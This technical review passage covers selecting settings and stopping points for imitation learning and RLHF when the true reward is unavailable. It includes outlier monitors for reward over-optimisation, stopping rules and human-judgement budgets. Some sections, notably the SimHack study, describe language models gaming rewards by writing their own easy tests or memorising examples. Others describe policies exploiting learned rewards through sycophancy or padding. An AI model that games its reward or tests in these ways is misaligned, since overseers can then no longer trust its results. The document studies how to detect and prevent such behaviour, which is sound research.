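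This happens because training reduces the errors that its loss measures and may not reduce others. Cloning trains a policy to minimise action error, so a low action error mainly shows that the optimiser worked. It is more informative about an adversarial agent, which was not trained to minimise it. Comparing the action errors of the two directly therefore gives cloning an unfair advantage.

State distance could favour PWIL in the same way, since PWIL minimises a bound on a similar distance. This doesn't seem to have caused much harm, because choosing the algorithm by state distance gave results comparable to the best algorithm's. A score that none of the algorithms optimises is still a safer way to choose between them.

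A similar precaution is to select hyperparameters with a different metric from the one used to report results. *Watch your neighbors* (2026), a paper on modelling chaotic systems, used a Sinkhorn divergence for selection for this reason. However, it computed the divergence on noise-free validation data, which a user with only noisy measurements would not have.

### Borrowing settings from another task

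Another option is to tune on a similar task with a known reward and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues chose the configuration with the best average return on one or more source tasks, then measured its return on the target task. Using more source tasks helped, but even with all the other tasks in a benchmark as sources, this method did worse than choosing the configuration by state distance on the target task.

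The results depended heavily on the algorithm. These are the returns on Humanoid, one of the hardest tasks.

| Algorithm | Settings chosen on Hopper | Settings chosen on Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial imitation | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| PWIL | 0.72 | 1.32 |

With adversarial imitation, settings tuned on Hopper produced a Humanoid agent barely better than a random policy. Settings tuned on Humanoid transferred much better to Hopper, scoring 0.91 compared with 1.19 for Hopper's own settings. In general, settings transferred better to easier tasks than to harder ones. The right-hand column relies on Humanoid's true return, so it overstates what a user would lose by borrowing settings.

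In Hussenot and colleagues' results, the settings for behavioural cloning transfer well from Gym to Adroit but not the other way, although the researchers write the opposite. Settings chosen on Ant, a Gym task, earned 1.01 on Adroit's door task, while settings chosen on the door task earned only 0.43 on Ant.

Poor transfer may mean that tasks need different settings, or that the algorithm's results vary from run to run. Borrowing settings from related tasks can still be worthwhile, since it requires no sweep on the new task. A compromise is to use related tasks to narrow the range of each setting and then choose within that range by state distance.

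### Dividing by the demonstrator's return

Comparing a policy's learned return with the demonstrator's return under the same reward can remove some of the drift. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to choose checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during training.

Their method trains a discriminator to judge whether the agent can get from one state to another in a single step. The agent earns a reward for reaching states from which it could step to a demonstrated state. This reward can shrink as the discriminator becomes more accurate, so the agent's raw return may fall while its behaviour improves. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the raw return rose and then fell, but the true return did not follow this pattern.

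The replacement is

relative reward = agent's learned return / demonstrator's learned return,

with both returns computed by the current discriminator. Suppose the agent earns 600 and the demonstrator 1,000 early in training, and later they earn 450 and 500. The raw return has fallen, but the relative reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

Chiang and colleagues tested this on the five Gym tasks with one demonstration each. The checkpoint with the highest relative reward had a true return 2% to 4% below the best checkpoint's. For PWIL checkpoints chosen by Wasserstein distance, the gap was 13% to 45%. The comparison favored PWIL, because the researchers reported the better of its selected and last checkpoints.

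These figures don't isolate the effect of the score, because each algorithm used a different score. If an algorithm's checkpoints all perform similarly, one picked at random will do nearly as well as the best. The test also covered only the choice of checkpoint. Chiang and colleagues chose the weight between their two reward terms with a grid search, though values from 0.1 to 0.9 all gave results near the demonstrator's.

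The division works only if the discriminator's errors affect both returns in about the same proportion. It could fail if the agent finds states that the discriminator wrongly rates as close to the demonstration, because the numerator would then grow while the denominator stayed the same.

### Newer tests on robots

State distance and relative reward both require running the policy. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot someone has to supervise each attempt and reset the scene. Two 2026 studies tested scores computed only from recorded demonstrations, using policies trained by imitation without reinforcement learning.

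*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared action error on 25 held-out demonstrations with 930 attempts by a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. The model with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The arm never moved from its resting position in 96% of that model's attempts. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Staying still may even lower the error, since it is the correct action during the pause before a demonstrator starts.

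Removing those pauses from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 5% to 49% in matched comparisons, but the held-out scores did not predict the improvement. Among policies of one type trained on the same amount of data, action error had no clear relationship with success. It was more informative when attempts in which the arm never started were excluded. A model called SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of attempts, and among the rest, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.81. These results come from one task, with about ten attempts per checkpoint and dimmer lighting than in the demonstrations.

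Cowling also found that training loss and action error can move in opposite directions. Diffusion Policy's loss measures how well it removes noise from corrupted actions. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose several-fold during training, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training.

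Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, but tested only final checkpoints on the robot. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this recommendation. It ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run, with ten runs on each of eight simulated tasks. The average results below used ten held-out demonstrations.

| Score | Rank correlation with success | Best checkpoint ranked first |
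|---|---|---|
| Action error | −0.22 | 0% |
| Training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | 31% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% |
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% |

The off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies from the range of expert actions in similar states. RACE, the researchers' own score, changes action error in two ways. It ignores differences no larger than those typically found between demonstrations in similar states. With δ as the policy's difference from the demonstrated action and η as that threshold, the basic score for a step is

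exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0)).

It then averages the running product of the scores along the demonstration, so an early mistake lowers the result more than a late one. Suppose every step in a 100-step demonstration scores 1 except for one that scores 0.1. The result is 0.27 if the low score comes at step 20 and 0.90 if it comes at step 90. An ordinary average would be 0.99 in both cases.

Action error can miss a large drop in success that RACE detects. Kim and colleagues added noise to a policy that puts a lid on a box, either a little on every action or more only while the robot aligned the lid. Action error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. With noise on every action, success fell by 4 percentage points and RACE by 1.4%. With noise only during alignment, success fell by 40 percentage points and RACE by 53%.

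RACE's own settings include the number of similar states to compare and the threshold. Averaged over demonstrations and other kinds of reference data, its rank correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with one shared set. Tuning the settings for ranking accuracy would require known success rates, so 0.69 is the safer figure for a new task. The score also works better for making a shortlist than for choosing the single best checkpoint. On held-out demonstrations, the best checkpoint was among RACE's top five in 95% of runs.

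Kim and colleagues also found that RACE agreed with success in 1,800 attempts on real robots. But they acknowledge that RACE can't show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes, or how it would behave in states missing from the demonstrations. An arm that never starts could therefore go unnoticed. Cowling proposes testing for that failure separately by showing the policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

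Neither study tested state distance. It should detect an arm that never moves, because the robot would visit only one of the many demonstrated states. But measuring it requires running the robot, and a person watching could often see whether the task succeeded. State distance is therefore most useful when it is hard to judge whether a policy succeeded, even though the policy is easy to run.

### When matching the demonstrator is the right test

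All these scores rely on the demonstrations being good. If the demonstrator hesitates before each grasp, a policy that copies the hesitation scores better than one that doesn't. The Gym demonstrations in the 2021 study came from agents trained on the true reward, and the Adroit demonstrations from an expert dataset, so the results may be close to a best case. Hussenot and colleagues leave imperfect demonstrations, partly hidden states and camera images as open problems.

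State distance also needs a meaningful way to compare two states. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a grid where neighbouring cells separated by a wall may be many steps apart. An agent rewarded for being close to the demonstrated path got stuck behind a wall near the goal. Distances are also the same in both directions, even though a car on a motorway can easily move forwards but not backwards. Raw pixel distances are unlikely to be useful for camera images, which first need converting into a more compact description. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns a distance from a small set of random transitions, which may improve the comparison but adds more settings to choose.

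The number of demonstrations may also matter. State distance worked well with 11 or 20 demonstrations, whereas selecting PWIL checkpoints by Wasserstein distance worked poorly when Chiang and colleagues had only one. The two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results.

Finally, these scores are suitable for choosing the best policy only if the goal is to match the demonstrator. If a demonstrator runs at 5 metres per second, a policy that runs at 6 will normally have a larger state distance than one that runs at 4.9, even if the designer wants speed. PWIL's return of 1.32 on Humanoid shows that a policy can outperform its demonstrator, but a score based on closeness does not count that in the policy's favour. A team that wants to exceed the demonstrations can still use these scores to discard broken runs, but it needs some true judgements to choose among the rest.

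## Using warning signals to choose settings and stop training

A team with expert demonstrations can score every configuration by how closely its policy matches the expert. A team that trains on preferences often has no expert to match, but it can watch for signs that a policy has started to exploit the learned reward. For example, the policy's answers may stop resembling the reference policy's, or its benchmark score may fall. The team can use these signs to eliminate a configuration or end a run early, but not to rank two policies that both look normal.

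### Counting outliers in a compressed reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that compresses each prompt and answer into a short vector s before scoring it. A language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate, the program draws s from the matching normal distribution, and a small network turns s into a reward. Training maximises

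log-likelihood of the recorded choices − a × KL(distribution of s ‖ standard normal),

where a is the compression weight. The second term makes it costly for s to carry information about the answer, so a detail should survive only if it helps predict people's choices. This discourages the model from relying on accidental patterns. But if raters consistently favour long answers for bad reasons, length does predict their choices, and compression has no reason to remove it.

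In simulated experiments with a gold reward, the gold score fell late in training under an ordinary reward model but kept rising under InfoRM, even when the researchers had flipped 25% of the preference labels. Miao and colleagues also noticed that when a policy over-optimised, many of its answers lay far from the reference policy's answers in InfoRM's compressed space.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a measure, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, which takes five steps to compute.

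1. Collect answers from the reference policy and from the policy in training, and compute the vector s for each.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference vectors. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
3. For each answer from the policy in training, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. Find the probability that a reference answer would be at least that far from the mean. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables.
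5. Flag the answer if this probability is below 1%, and report the share of answers flagged.

A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where the reference answers vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to d² on the first coordinate and 25 on the second.

InfoRM's default vector has 128 coordinates, so d² for reference answers has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. The cut is 168 because only 1% of reference answers exceed it. This corresponds to a d of about 13.0, compared with 11.3 for a typical answer, so a flagged answer may be only 15% further out than usual. With 256 coordinates, the cut rises to about 312. A policy identical to the reference policy should have about 1% of its answers flagged, so a clear rise above 1% is the warning.

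In practice, the measure may flag well over 1% of the reference policy's own answers. A covariance matrix for 128 coordinates has 8,256 distinct entries, and estimating them from too few answers makes new answers look unusual. With 1,000 normally distributed reference vectors, a cutoff of 168 would flag about 14% of new answers from the reference policy. With 10,000, it would flag about 1.4%. Miao and colleagues also discard reference answers that lie too far out, which shrinks the covariance and raises the number of flags. They then apply an extra mapping that makes exploitative answers stand out more. It is therefore safer to run the measure on held-out reference answers first and use the share flagged as the baseline.

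### Choosing weights and stopping points with it

The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. In place of the KL penalty, Miao and colleagues maximise

E[r] − b × E[d],

where b is the distance weight. They then used the outlier measure to choose both weights on Llama2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. When the compression weight a was below 0.1, the share of outliers rose sharply late in training. When the distance weight b was below 0.1, the share was also elevated. At 0.1 and above, both problems disappeared. The researchers recommend 0.1 for each, because stronger compression might discard useful information and a stronger distance penalty would restrict the policy more than necessary.

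The share of outliers has to act as a limit, rather than a score to optimise across a sweep, because it is lowest for a policy that has not moved at all. Minimising it would always favour more restraint. A second criterion must then decide among the values that pass, and here it was a preference for the weakest restraint. GPT-4's win rates also peaked at 0.1 for both weights, which supports the choice. If the test used the tenfold steps of the main experiments (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1), the real boundary could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1.

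Miao and colleagues also tested the measure as a way to decide when to stop training. They trained Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model and ended the run based on outliers in InfoRM's compressed space. On two sets of prompts, the resulting model had a higher GPT-4 win rate than one trained to the end. It also did better than a model trained with a KL penalty, whose strength they had chosen from eight values. Their description omits how large a rise triggered the stop, so a user would have to set that level. But this may be the most useful of their tests for someone who already has a reward model, because the training objective did not include the distance, so the policy had no direct incentive to keep it low.

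### Why a low reading proves little

Using the outlier measure to set the distance weight is partly circular, because the weight multiplies the same distance that the measure reports. Suppose the best policy at weight b₁ has average reward r₁ and average distance d₁, and the best policy at a larger weight b₂ has r₂ and d₂. Each is the best at its own weight, so

r₁ − b₁d₁ ≥ r₂ − b₁d₂ and r₂ − b₂d₂ ≥ r₁ − b₂d₁.

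Adding the two inequalities gives (b₂ − b₁)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 0. A larger weight therefore never increases the average distance at the optimum, and it will usually reduce the share of outliers.

The argument doesn't depend on what the distance measures. Raising b would lower the reading even if the vectors came from a network with random weights and had nothing to do with quality. Tuning the KL penalty until the KL divergence looks small has the same flaw. A high reading is still informative, because it means the penalty is too weak to keep the policy where the designer wanted it.

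Evidence that the distance penalty helps has to come from some other measurement. GPT-4 compared InfoRM policies on Llama2-7B trained with and without the penalty. On prompts about avoiding harm, the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%, with ties in the rest. Its advantage was much smaller on prompts about being helpful, where it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

The compression weight affects both the reward that the policy optimizes and the space in which the distance is calculated. If distances are calculated in each InfoRM model's own space, a strongly compressed model may show few outliers simply because its vectors contain too little information to distinguish unusual answers from ordinary ones. Measuring every policy in the space of one fixed model would avoid this.

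Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label exploitation, asking it whether each answer repeated itself, was needlessly cautious or strayed from the question. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the answers it marked as exploitation were consistently outliers. But a confident factual error or a flattering reply fits none of the three descriptions, and GPT-4 might also prefer such an answer when comparing two models. The labels and the win rates could then agree and both be wrong. A check with human raters, or with a gold reward that GPT-4 did not supply, would be more convincing.

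The method also depends on the type of reward model. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, the vectors were more scattered and the outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitative answers. Miao and colleagues had reported the same contrast in 2024. A team with an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train a second, compressed one as a monitor. The method also depends on the distance measure, since neither straight-line nor cosine distance separated the exploitative answers from the rest in a comparison on Llama2-7B.

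Even with a suitable model, a test that adds up 128 coordinates can miss a change concentrated in one of them. Suppose training shifts every answer by three standard deviations along only one direction, perhaps the one that corresponds to length. The average d² rises only from 128 to 137, and the test flags about 4% of answers. A 1% test on that direction alone would flag about 66%, so suspected features such as length or refusal rate are worth plotting separately.

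The opposite error is also possible, since an excellent answer may be unlike anything the reference policy writes and therefore be an outlier. Miao and colleagues argue theoretically for penalising it anyway. They assume that the reward is a linear function of the vector and that the preference data come from the reference policy. The data then determine the function's coefficients only to within some margin, and the worst-case reward for an answer is the estimated reward minus a constant times its distance. By this argument, the rewards of distant answers are uncertain, and some of these answers may deserve their high scores.

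### Stopping when evaluations decline

A simpler warning is a fall in some outside measure of quality. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for platforms where many customers share processors. The platform evaluates each model at regular intervals, for example on a benchmark or by its win rate. If the score drops at two evaluations in a row, the platform ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to someone else.

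They tested the rule in a simulator with 200 fine-tuning jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning on a learned reward. In 60% of those, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise. With evaluations every 15% of training, the rule caught 99.3% of the failing runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were failing.

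Zhang and colleagues report a 1.5% false-alarm rate on healthy reinforcement learning runs, but they seem to have counted other kinds of job in the denominator. A rule that stopped every reinforcement learning run should have a false-alarm rate of 100%, but their calculation gives only 64.5%. If only healthy reinforcement learning runs were counted, the 1.5% rate would rise to about 2.3%, which is still low.

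Frequent evaluations made a large difference.

| Interval between evaluations (share of training) | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

This is because the rule needs two evaluations after the peak. If a run peaks 65% of the way through, the rule can first stop it at 75% with evaluations every 5%, or at 90% with evaluations every 15%. With evaluations every 30%, only the one at 90% falls between the peak and the end, so the rule can't stop the run early.

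Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues do not report for each interval. If a run's true quality has levelled off and the noise in each score is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of appearing in falling order. The chance that the rule stops such a run at some point is about 51% over six evaluations and about 97% over twenty. Stopping on a permanent plateau does little harm, because the best checkpoint is kept, but the rule would also end a run that was about to improve again. One remedy is to require a drop larger than the noise. With 200 comparisons per evaluation, for example, a 2-point fall in the win rate is well within the noise and should not count.

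The rule did better than stopping when the training loss levelled off, which caught only 38.3% of the failing runs. The loss reflects progress on the learned reward, which continues whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors in that reward, and it levels off in both cases when further gains become harder to find. This is a good reason to distrust the loss, but the simulation doesn't test it, because its designers made the loss level off between 50% and 70% of the way through both failing and healthy runs.

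The same caution applies to the other results because formulas generated every training curve. The failing runs were loosely modelled on the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and each rose once and then fell. Real runs can collapse suddenly, as Beigi and colleagues saw in programming tasks, or recover after a dip. When the standard deviation of the noise in the scores reached 0.12, the rule's precision fell from 98.3% to 81.1%, and the share of failing runs it caught fell from 99.3% to 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues say replaying the rule on records of real training runs is the main validation still missing.

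The rule also can't catch a failure that the evaluation misses, such as padding that a model judge favours.

### Predicting when exploitation will begin

Both warnings appear after a run has started to go wrong. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the problem before training. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems that contained a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own easy test. In the rest, it could memorise the examples in the prompt.

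They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. A model that exploited it more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of answers sampled per prompt and the learning rate all affected when onset occurred, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps.

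SimHack simulates training without the model's parameters. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities that an answer is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws answers at random from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities on every prompt using effects learned from real runs. For example, if exploitation earns a high reward on one prompt, it becomes more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely times for exploitation to begin.

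Deng and colleagues fitted this simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for the larger model under eight combinations of settings that they had not used for fitting. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs were used to predict the median of five others. Both errors were exactly zero for one combination, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that combination, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The rank correlation between predicted and real onset was 0.85.

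Prediction takes little enough compute that developers can compare many options. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours altogether, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, and the simulations took almost none. Deng and colleagues used the simulations to choose four ways of ordering the same training prompts, then trained real models with each. On average, the onset of exploitation came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and before onset the models solved slightly more problems without exploiting the reward. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives.

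These results don't transfer directly to learned rewards. In this experiment the reward comes from running code tests, and the researchers used a full set of tests to label every answer as correct or exploitative. Nobody has such labels when the true reward is unavailable. A team could try substituting outlier flags or a model judge's verdicts, but SimHack would then predict when those signals appear, and it would miss whatever they miss. The threshold is also late for practical use, since half the answers are already exploitative at onset.

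The ideas of treating prompt order as a setting worth tuning and learning about failures from small runs do carry over. If a large run must go ahead despite a known flaw in the reward, a predicted onset can also be used to set its maximum length. The early end of the predicted range is a safer limit than the median, because half the runs reach onset before the median.

### Rejecting on a warning without approving on silence

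A warning can be reason enough to reject a configuration, but a configuration that triggers no warning may still be bad. Suppose half the configurations in a sweep over-optimise, and a signal flags 70% of those and 5% of the others. A flagged configuration then has a 93% chance of over-optimising, which is usually enough to drop it when there are alternatives. An unflagged one still has a 24% chance of over-optimising.

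A second signal with the same accuracy would reduce that chance to 9% if its mistakes were independent of the first signal's. If both rely on the same judge, they may miss the same failures, and the chance could stay close to 24%. An outlier measure combined with human ratings of a few dozen answers is therefore probably more informative than two measures that both depend on GPT-4.

The rates in this example are invented, and a real team won't know them for a kind of exploitation it has never seen. It can at least measure false alarms on held-out reference answers. It should set the threshold before looking at the sweep, because otherwise it could easily move the threshold until a favourite configuration passes. If training directly penalises a signal, the team can still use a warning from it to reject a configuration, but the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that the configuration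 is sound. To a lesser degree, this also applies to any signal the team has used to reject many earlier configurations, since some of those that passed may merely avoid detection.

The team should also read a sample of the flagged answers before discarding a run. If the answers are unusual but good, the team can keep the run and raise the warning threshold for later sweeps. If they share an obvious fault, such as refusing harmless requests, the team should measure that fault directly in every other configuration, including those that raised no alarm. When every configuration triggers a warning, choosing the one with the weakest warning is a poor solution, because the cause may be a setting outside the sweep, as with the learning rate in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, or a reward model that needs new comparisons.

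## Spending a small number of true judgements

Selection scores and warning signals can shorten a list of configurations, but they often can't show which of the last few is best. Choosing between those requires human judgements, from experts if the task is specialised, and most teams can collect only a few hundred or a few thousand.

### Judge what the finalists produce

These judgements are most useful on answers from policies the team might release. In the three-output example, the reference policy gives the bad answer C only 2% of the time, so ten of its answers have an 18% chance of including C. The policy trained at β = 0.005 gives C 69% of the time, so ten of its answers will almost certainly include several. Comparing more answers from the reference policy would mostly train the reward model on A and B, which it already ranks correctly.

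*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports a similar result for correcting a model judge before training on it. The researchers labelled samples from an "envelope" distribution, which they derived from the policy that optimising against the uncorrected judge would produce. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labelling on-policy samples left the judge's error in place, and training then exploited it. Labelling the same number of envelope samples reduced the exploitation. The supporting theory assumes that the judge is already close to the true objective.

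### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose raters prefer configuration X's answers to Y's at a true rate p. A test with 5% significance wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and one with 80% power detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of comparisons needed for both is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

| True win rate p | Comparisons needed |
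|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

If each comparison of two long reports takes five minutes, 780 of them take 65 hours.

Choosing a configuration takes less evidence than claiming it is better. With 200 comparisons and a true win rate of 55%, the better configuration comes out ahead about 92% of the time, though the result is often not statistically significant. If the two take the same resources to run, picking the one that is ahead is reasonable.

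Testing more candidates increases the number of comparisons needed for each one. Ten independent tests at 5% significance have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The usual correction runs each test at 0.5%, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate to about 1,330 per candidate, or about 13,300 for all ten.

Comparing the two finalists directly takes far fewer judgements than comparing each with the same reference answers. If X wins 50% of its comparisons with the reference and Y wins 55%, detecting the gap takes about 1,565 comparisons per finalist, or 3,130 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Y would also win 55% of direct comparisons with X, and 780 of those are enough to detect the gap.

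All these figures hold only if the judgements are independent. If four raters judge each of 195 prompts and their judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 780 judgements carry only as much information as 312 independent ones. For a fixed number of judgements, it is usually better to cover more prompts with fewer raters on each.

### Dropping weak candidates in rounds

A team can avoid most of the true judgements needed to test many candidates by dropping the weak ones early. Suppose it starts with eight configurations and compares their answers with reference answers.

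1. Collect 100 judgements for each of the eight and keep the best four.
2. Collect 200 new judgements for each of the four and keep the best two.
3. Compare the two finalists directly on 780 new prompts.

This takes 2,380 judgements, while giving all eight candidates 780 each would take 6,240. If the best candidate wins 60% of comparisons with the reference and the other seven win 50%, it has about a 3% chance of being eliminated in the first round and 1% in the second. If it wins only 55%, its chance of being eliminated in the first round alone rises to about 18%, although eliminating it matters less because its advantage is smaller.

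The final comparison needs new judgements because some of the remaining candidates scored well in earlier rounds by chance. The new judgements are used for only one test, so they need no correction for having compared many candidates. The team can use a cheap model judge for the first round if it is confident that the judge won't eliminate good candidates.

### Calibrating the strength once with HedgeTune

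Judgements can also be used to estimate the best strength directly. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for methods that draw several answers from the reference policy and choose one by learned reward. It requires the choice of sampling method and a set of answers with both learned and true rewards, but not the language model's probabilities.

The algorithm uses the true rewards v(u) at learned-reward percentiles u to estimate how the average true reward changes with the strength. It searches for the strength at which this rate of change is zero.

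| Method | How it picks an answer | Condition at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | highest of n | ∫ v(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0 |
| Soft best-of-n | from n answers, with probability proportional to exp(λu) | covariance of v(u) and u within each set of n, averaged over sets, = 0 |
| Best-of-Poisson | highest of 1 + N, where N is a Poisson random number with mean μ | E[v(u)(u − 1 + u/(μu + 1))] = 0 |

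For best-of-n, the program solves for n as if it were continuous and rounds the result. For soft best-of-n, the user fixes n and the program solves for λ.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The average true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks where n² = 156, or n ≈ 12.5. HedgeTune recovered this peak exactly. The average is 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13, and 0.32 for the best of 80.

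A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. Half of the models were trained with 25% of the labels wrong. Each model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, an ordinary hyperparameter search could find a good n. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and stayed nearly level as n increased further. For reward models that were misleading from the start, the best setting was n = 1 or λ = 0, either of which ignores the learned reward.

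The method relies on the true reward having a single turning point, which requires stronger conditions than the paper gives, as shown earlier. A zero rate of change can also mark a minimum. With some of the reward models, the true reward fell and then rose, so in those cases the solution would be the worst setting. The user should therefore check that the average true reward rises before the solution and falls after it.

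The main practical difficulty is getting enough true rewards, since the experiment had about 10 million gold scores. Suppose a team has people rate 500 random reference answers. To estimate the result of best-of-50, the calculation puts most weight on the few answers with the highest learned rewards, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted ratings. The team would do better to rate more of the high-scoring answers and correct for the uneven sampling. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a model judge or a more expensive reward model for the calibration, but the result then depends on how accurate that substitute is.

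*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the idea to the weights for combining several models, using a small number of calibration prompts. For tasks such as mathematics problems, known correct answers can replace the ratings.

HedgeTune might also help set a KL penalty. With percentiles as the reward, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same average reward. A team could therefore use it to explore penalty strengths without training a policy for each. But Best-of-Poisson reaches only about 4.7 nats when it draws an average of 301 answers, so a team could learn little from it about reinforcement learning runs that reach tens of nats or more.

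### When something changes after calibration

The "one-time" calibration holds only while the reward model, prompts and policy stay the same. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, retraining the reward model with different data could change a late peak into an immediate decline. *Whether or Where?* (2026) sets limits on n based on how well the highest learned rewards match true quality. The worst mismatches were concentrated in code generation, so a limit set on general conversation could be too high for a programming assistant. The researchers describe their limits as specific to one task, policy and reward model, and recommend independent validation.

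A new policy changes what each percentile means, because a learned reward that was exceptional for the old policy may be ordinary for the new one. The new policy may also make errors that the old one never made.

A small new sample of true ratings can show whether the old calibration still holds. The team uses that calibration to predict each answer's true rating from its learned reward, collects the real ratings, and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 ratings give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.08. The sample should include high-scoring answers, because the average error on ordinary answers can be small even when the calibration is wrong for high-scoring ones.

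### Does an accurate reward model train a good policy?

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly. Measuring it takes little compute because it doesn't require a trained policy, and teams often use it to choose a reward model's learning rate, training data and number of epochs (passes through the data). The evidence for this practice is mixed.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used each model to select the best of 16 answers on other tasks. Benchmark scores correlated with the resulting performance at 0.87.

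The relationship was much weaker when 17 of the reward models were used to train policies with PPO. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint over several settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a top score. Lowering the penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

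*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that reward model accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, the gradient is small and training is slow. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold.

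To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B with six reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. These are the correlations with the increase in gold reward after one pass through the prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the initial policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

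The negative correlations don't establish a general rule. One of the six models was artificial, with perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance, and it strongly affects a correlation over so few points. Variance also doesn't measure a reward model's quality. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance raised the learned reward most but didn't produce the best policies, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between initial policies.

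Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The reward models' accuracy had a correlation of less than 0.4 with the increase in gold reward, and in some settings the correlation was negative. One reason is that some errors help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at first, a policy trained on the true reward may settle on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 can lead the policy to the best answer sooner.

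Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the policy's average learned reward, since training is unlikely to favour those answers. The adjusted measure usually predicted better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

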